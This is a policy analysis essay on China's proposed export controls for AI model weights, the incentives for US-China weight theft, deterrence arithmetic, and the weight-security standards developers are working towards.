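The ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). A model that ranks eighth in March and fifteenth in September might therefore need a licence only in March. But a model above two trillion parameters would stay above the limit however far its ranking fell, unless the ministry changed the list. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced.

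A developer could also design a model with just under two trillion parameters, or hurry to publish a larger one before the rules become final.

### A separate test for training data

Reports differ on how the draft treats models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a restriction on models trained on such data that also have at least two trillion parameters. On that reading, a very large model trained without important data could escape the restriction.

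Bloomberg's version is probably a mistake, because lawyers who analysed the draft treat the data test as a separate entry. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, citing the announcement's annex, writes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that a model excused from the data test can still need a licence for its size, computing or capability. Akin and National Law Review also list the data test separately, and 玉渊谭天 writes that the data restrictions apply regardless of a model's size.

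Under the data test, a developer would not need a licence if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used. The second exception would apply only if the important data did not substantially improve core research in a sensitive field, the developer took security measures, and the model's answers did not reproduce the data. China also has a stricter category, "core data", and the draft would ban the export of models that were trained on it and are offered as a service.

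Developers may find these rules hard to follow. A company that collected trillions of words from many sources might not know whether 0.05 or 0.2 percent of them counted as important data. It would then have a reason to keep the model in China until officials gave clearer advice.

### Publishing is easier than selling a copy

The licence requirement would cover a model's weights, important checkpoints, underlying source code and design, as well as methods for training it or running it faster. According to the ministry's explanation, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows what this would mean for a model that met one of the three tests.

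| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No technology-export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | No technology-export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which the ministry says would be automatic |
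| Sends secret weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption covers only technology that is already public, not all open-source models, as some coverage might suggest. K3 would be exempt, but National Law Review points out that the first release of a new model would not. Its developer would need a licence. The ministry promises that getting one will be little more than a formality, but the government has not yet defined who qualifies or how to apply.

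Automatic licences for foreign deals that leave ownership in China are for medicine, according to IT之家's summary of the announcement, *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, mistakenly suggests that companies could generally get them. A Chinese AI company would need an ordinary licence to send secret weights to one Brazilian bank, but could publish the same weights to the whole world under an automatic one.

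This makes more sense if officials want to stop foreign buyers from acquiring exclusive control of Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus, than if they want to keep China's best models secret. For weights, the draft favours what Chinese developers already do, which is either publish a model for everyone or sell access to it from China.

The draft's licences would also strengthen secrecy around the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and methods for connecting clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Chinese companies already kept much of this to themselves.

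### What exporters have to report now

Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. They report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). National Law Review describes registration as a filing that does not require approval.

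The announcement doesn't explicitly state whether publishing weights counts as licensing them abroad. But the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the changes were still a draft, and it suspects that Beijing wants better information before deciding what to control. If so, officials can learn from DeepSeek's and MiniMax's filings what they would give up by allowing open releases, or what they could threaten to stop.

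### Would secret weights make China fear theft?

If Beijing had made Moonshot keep K3's weights secret for six months instead of eleven days, a thief who published them in the first week could have ended the company's exclusive sales nearly six months early. Each new model held back this way would give China more to lose.

Keeping a model closed might also make its theft matter more to the government, because officials who had classified it as a controlled technology would have their own reasons to care. Making the theft a national-security offence would be a stronger sign of government concern, but that idea comes from one anonymous source and does not appear in the ministry's explanation of Announcement 48.

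American developers would still gain little from a model weaker than their own. But if American spies could no longer download K3's successor, they might steal it to test its ability to attack computer networks. The theft would do Moonshot little harm as long as the files stayed secret, and Washington would probably carry it out whether or not China refrained from stealing American models. The threat would therefore not deter China from stealing.

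To hurt China, Washington would have to leak the weights. It might hesitate, because criminals could then use a powerful model and American developers would have to compete with a free one.

Suppose closing its models raised China's loss in the repeated game from 2 to 5, while its gain from stealing stayed at 10. If China were certain of retaliation, the additional penalty needed for restraint would fall from 9.1 to 10/0.9 − 5, or about 6.1. If it thought the probability of retaliation was only one in three, its expected loss would be about 1.7 and the penalty would have to be about 9.4, which is no improvement on the original 9.1.

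The result would change if Chinese models caught up, because China would have less to gain from stealing American weights and America would have more to gain from stealing Chinese ones. If China's gain fell to 7 and its loss rose to 8, it would hold back without any additional penalty, since 0.9 × 8 is 7.2, which is more than 7. Closure would therefore help most if the capability gap also disappeared.

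### Could Beijing use the next model as leverage?

Secret weights would also let Beijing withhold models from American companies, many of which now rely on Chinese models they can download and adapt. In *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, the commentator 王 (2026) lists the programming company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the information company Thomson Reuters among these companies. Cursor released Composer 2 in March without naming the model it was built on. Within a day, a developer found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the service's records. Other companies may also not disclose which models they use, which makes American dependence hard to measure.

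Without new Chinese open models, these companies would have to pay more or accept weaker models. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American models. Cloud companies that sell access to Chinese open models would lose business. Customers could still use a Chinese developer's own online service, but banks and law firms might not want to send confidential documents to China.

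OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face less pressure to cut their prices. American developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, might win customers who wanted a replacement they could run themselves. Some American experts already want the government to regulate the use of Chinese models. If Beijing threatened to withhold those models, some of the Americans it hoped to frighten might therefore welcome the threat.

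Beijing could not take back models that developers have already published. People around the world have copies of K3's weights, which work without Moonshot's servers. Moonshot could delete its own copy or change the terms for later versions, but people could still run the copies they have. The Chinese draft reflects this by exempting technology that is already public from the controls.

American users would therefore not return to the best American open model if China stopped publishing. Kimi K2.6 scored eleven points higher than OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Moonshot had withheld a successor that scored another four points higher, American companies would have missed that gain but could still have used K2.6. They could also have trained it further, as Cursor did with K2.5. The damage would grow over time as newer models improved on the old ones, but American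 companies would also have more time to find a substitute.

China also can't punish just one country by withholding open models, because anyone can download published weights. With minerals, it can refuse a licence to an American buyer and still grant one to a Brazilian. Withholding a model from American companies would hurt users in poorer countries that Beijing hopes to win over, as well as Chinese developers who give their models away to attract customers. Beijing could send weights privately to selected foreign partners, but each copy would increase the risk of a leak.

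This leverage is therefore slow and imprecise as a response to American penalties for weight theft, but it could still influence a close decision. If Washington were considering whether to blacklist Moonshot, American companies waiting for its next model would have a reason to object. Beijing might also offer continued open releases in return for chips, which would ease Chinese developers' shortage of computing power.

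Such a bargain would give Beijing a further reason to fear theft, because a leak would destroy the value of a model it was withholding. But the bargain would also give Washington more reason to steal the model, so a Chinese promise not to steal would be less likely to keep the weights safe.

### What happened when Washington cut off access?

The United States had shown in June how much more quickly a government can cut off a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models. According to 王, the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its weaker models remained available.

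The US government lifted the controls after 18 days. 王 reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate with government reviews of new models and to report security risks, while the Commerce Department kept the power to cut off access again. Fable became publicly available again, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organizations.

The June order restricted who could use the models, although nobody outside Anthropic had the weights. The Chinese draft would instead restrict who could receive weights, without limiting online use. Under the draft, an American could still use a restricted Chinese model through its developer's website, whereas a Chinese company could not legally use Fable while the June order was in force.

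The June order worked immediately because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. That dependence also meant that banks, hospitals and software companies lost a service they relied on. Security researchers protested that the order harmed people defending computer networks. If China offered its best models only as an online service, Beijing would gain the same power to cut off foreigners, with the same risk of driving them away.

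王 argues that companies adopted Chinese open models because they feared that a government or the supplier would cut off their access to closed American ones. The June order fits this argument but can't explain Cursor's choice in March, for which lower prices and the ability to change the model are simpler explanations. Still, a company that had just lost Fable for 18 days would have a new reason to prefer running a model on its own machines.

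The order carried a second warning for China. Two people told Reuters that Chinese officials feared Washington would use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. If American companies could build such a model and keep it from China, officials had reason both to protect Chinese models and to want the American model's weights. Restricting exports of Chinese models would not help them get those weights.

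### Closure, selective control or bargaining?

China may be starting to close its models. Lim Kyung-tae, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that Chinese companies were already closing their most advanced models and that the trend would grow. Alibaba's decisions and the summer meetings support his view. The draft supports it less, because it promises automatic licences for open releases.

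The Commerce Ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that controls are needed to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write malicious software. 玉渊谭天 adds that officials consulted companies and adjusted the technical limits over several months. The text of the rules fits this account of selective controls better than it fits a general closure. The account is also consistent with a split that Kyunghyang Shinmun describes as possible, in which developers keep publishing general models but hold back the most advanced ones.

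Later releases have not tested the promise. The Chinese company iFlytek published a model with 293 billion parameters on 22 October, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) described China Telecom's open Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters. Both models are about a seventh of the size that would require a licence.

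Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. HK01 welcomes it as leverage to match American controls on chips. Ryan Etzcorn, of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that better relations with the West would not make it stand still. China has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020, after Donald Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, China added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

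The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it intends to treat some foreign partners better than others, even though it says the new rules are not aimed at any country. This weakens 玉渊谭天's contrast between a neutral Chinese system and an American one that sorts countries into friends and rivals.

China can restrict releases selectively and also use the restrictions to bargain. Officials can grant every licence automatically this year, then delay one next year when a trade dispute makes the delay useful. The first real test will come when Moonshot or Alibaba tries to publish a new model with more than two trillion parameters under the final rules. If the licence arrives within days, China will still have few secret weights to lose. If it doesn't, Beijing will have to decide whether to withhold the model permanently or only until it is offered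 something in return.

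## Can the United States manage without reciprocity?

If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, Washington will have few Chinese model weights it can threaten to steal in return. It might not need that threat if American developers made their own models very hard to steal, or published them too. China might also refrain from stealing because it too has criminals and terrorists to fear.

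### What would it take to keep a state out?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with armed men. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, it defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

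| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who opened which files |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
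| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

Levels 4 and 5 of RAND's security scale are meant to protect against attackers such as Chinese intelligence agencies. At level 5, everyone who enters the room with the weights is supervised, and even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out. Engineers can't connect an outside device to the network to fix an urgent fault. RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

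RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns level 5 into a draft set of requirements, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Model weights would be kept in enclaves, each inside a single facility, and a physical limit on the outgoing connection would slow a thief even if every other defence had failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one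 model at several sites.

The draft aims for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state. Developers also need better chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer around them to protect the weights.

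A model that customers use over the internet can't run on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues designed their isolated network for training and internal work, so developers could protect unreleased models better than the ones they sell. The unreleased models may also need protection most. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company did not intend to release. But suddenly isolating such models could tempt Beijing to sabotage.

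### How secure are the developers now?

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) claims protection against most non-state attackers. The claim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic writes that defending against them would take more investment than it had made. This protection is closest to RAND's level 3, but falls short of it on insiders.

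Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days to copy, giving the company time to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, says that concerns about hacking led to changes in the report's section on weight security, so the protections may have improved since February.

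Outside assessors remained concerned about developers' security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized Anthropic for setting no measurable security threshold. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only developer that said it wanted to protect weights against states, but it seemed unlikely to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research.

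Suppliers are a weak point. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company opened it to selected organizations, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A state could also try to reach a model's weights through a supplier, although copying weights is not the same as using a model.

### How much would better security help?

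Even imperfect security is useful. In the repeated game, China gains 10 each half-year it steals, and the United States needs an extra penalty of 9.1 to deter it. If some attempts fail, China's expected gain falls, and so does the penalty needed to deter it. The table holds China's loss from American theft at 2 and its weight on the next period at 0.9.

| Chance that China succeeds in a half-year | Expected gain | Penalty needed if America punishes every attempt | Penalty needed if America punishes only successful thefts |
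|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1 | none | 0.1 |

Halving China's chance of success cuts the penalty needed to deter it by more than half. The 7 units of trade penalty that America could spare in the mineral example were too few before, but would now be more than enough. A penalty of 15 would also deter China if China thought it only 27 percent likely, instead of 61 percent.

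The first column covers all of China's attempts in a half-year combined. If each of five independent attempts had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67 percent. The cost of trying won't deter China much either. RAND points out that states reuse their hacking tools, so another attack costs little more. Even a $1 billion operation would be cheap compared with Anthropic's annual revenue.

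Spies who can't get the weights may go after research methods instead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that methods are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. But a Chinese developer would still need chips to train a model using a stolen method, so stealing methods saves much less computing than stealing weights.

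Defence has a large advantage over every penalty discussed so far because it works without Chinese cooperation and doesn't require Washington to prove who the thief was.

### What if there were nothing to steal?

American developers could also remove the reason for theft by publishing every model as soon as they finished it. RAND left open-weight models out of its study because nobody gains by guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

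The American debate about open weights in 2026 mostly concerned other benefits. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, some security experts argued that every defender should be able to use it to find and fix software flaws, Fortune (2026) reported. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems.

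R Street's *Model Panic* argues that restricting access to a model does not keep others from getting the same capabilities. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. The paper also argues that America built its lead in software on open projects such as Linux. If Beijing restricts its models too, American open models could become the only ones that neither government can switch off.

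Vidoc and Aisle had an easier task than Mythos because they searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws. In AISI's tests, open models were still months behind at hacking. If R Street is right that open models can already do what Mythos does, a stolen copy of Mythos is worth little, and theft is a smaller problem than it seems. If R Street is wrong, publishing Mythos would give everyone an ability that most attackers lack.

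Publishing American models would also give China what it would otherwise have to steal. America's loss would be certain instead of possible, and it might be larger because every other competitor would get the files too. Chinese developers could build their next models on the American ones, which would eliminate most of the American lead.

American developers would also lose revenue, because other companies could sell access to the American models, as they do with K3. The developers could demand licence fees, as Moonshot does, but would struggle to collect them in China. R Street expects openness to win America more users abroad, which would help American influence but wouldn't necessarily fund the training of new models.

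The danger from criminals and other states is harder to quantify. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of Claude by suspected state groups, criminals and spyware companies. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Almost none of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, it could not have stopped these users by closing their accounts. R Street itself mentions that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to remove the safety controls from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The testing and voluntary guidelines that R Street recommends would help honest users more than hinder those hackers.

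American developers would give up much less by publishing only older or weaker models, but this would barely reduce the incentive to steal. Stealing GPT-5.5 would have gained a Chinese developer six points on the Epoch index over Kimi K2.6, which it could already download. OpenAI's release of the weaker gpt-oss-120b did not reduce that gain. To cut it to two points, OpenAI would have had to publish a model nearly as good as its best. Even a developer that published everything it sold would still have unsold models, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", to protect.

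### Does a shared danger discourage theft?

Both governments have reasons to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Brookings reports that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on best practices to stop non-state actors from getting hold of AI models. The Wire China argues that a serious incident involving an open-weight model could cause a public backlash in both countries. Chinese regulators urged open-model developers in 2025 to check more carefully for security flaws, and a government-affiliated institute tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

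This gives America and China each a reason to guard their own models whatever the other does, but little reason not to steal the other's. A Chinese agency that copied Mythos and kept it on a secure server would be keeping it from criminals, just as Anthropic does.

The extra copy could still leak. RAND notes that even American intelligence agencies have lost closely guarded secrets. Suppose a stolen model had a 5 percent chance of leaking from the Chinese agency in any half-year, and a leak would do China 40 units of harm. The expected harm of 2 would lower China's gain from theft from 10 to 8 and the necessary penalty from 9.1 to 6.9. A leak would have to do 164 units of harm, more than sixteen times what China gains from a half-year of theft, for the risk alone to make a penalty unnecessary.

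Beijing doesn't seem to consider the danger that serious. It lets Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone, including criminals, can download, and its draft export rules would still allow this.

A dangerous American model can give China a reason to steal it. According to Brookings, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws with Mythos grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A stolen copy would help China find flaws in its own software before American spies could use them. Anthropic could weaken this motive by reporting serious flaws to Chinese software makers without giving them the model, though American agencies might want to keep some of those flaws secret for their own use.

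Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent, because every country has reason to fear an epidemic and that still did not ensure restraint. The R Street Institute points out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Moscow evidently thought it could control the danger, and a government with a stolen AI model could easily think the same.

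### What have Washington and Beijing discussed?

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. At the May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue.

After their September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The reported terms included no promise to refrain from stealing models.

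Theft doesn't appear in the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November either. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the spying allegations surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive had not come up. If the presidents didn't discuss those allegations, they probably didn't negotiate about stolen weights.

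Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has come closest to proposing that the American and Chinese governments agree to restrain theft. Brookings quotes his idea for a crisis mechanism in which the governments would set red lines on several subjects, including "model theft". It is unclear from the quotation whether he meant theft by the governments themselves or only by others. Brookings considers the plan too ambitious for now and would limit the talks to exchanging technical advice, with no concessions on either side.

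Trump's dislike of regulation needn't rule out a promise not to steal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, but this promise would restrict spies rather than developers.

The September channel could still help if criminals stole a model. Washington could warn Beijing that the weights were for sale, and Beijing could offer evidence that its own agencies were not involved, which would reduce the risk of punishing the wrong party. Neither government would have any reason to use the channel to report a theft it had committed.
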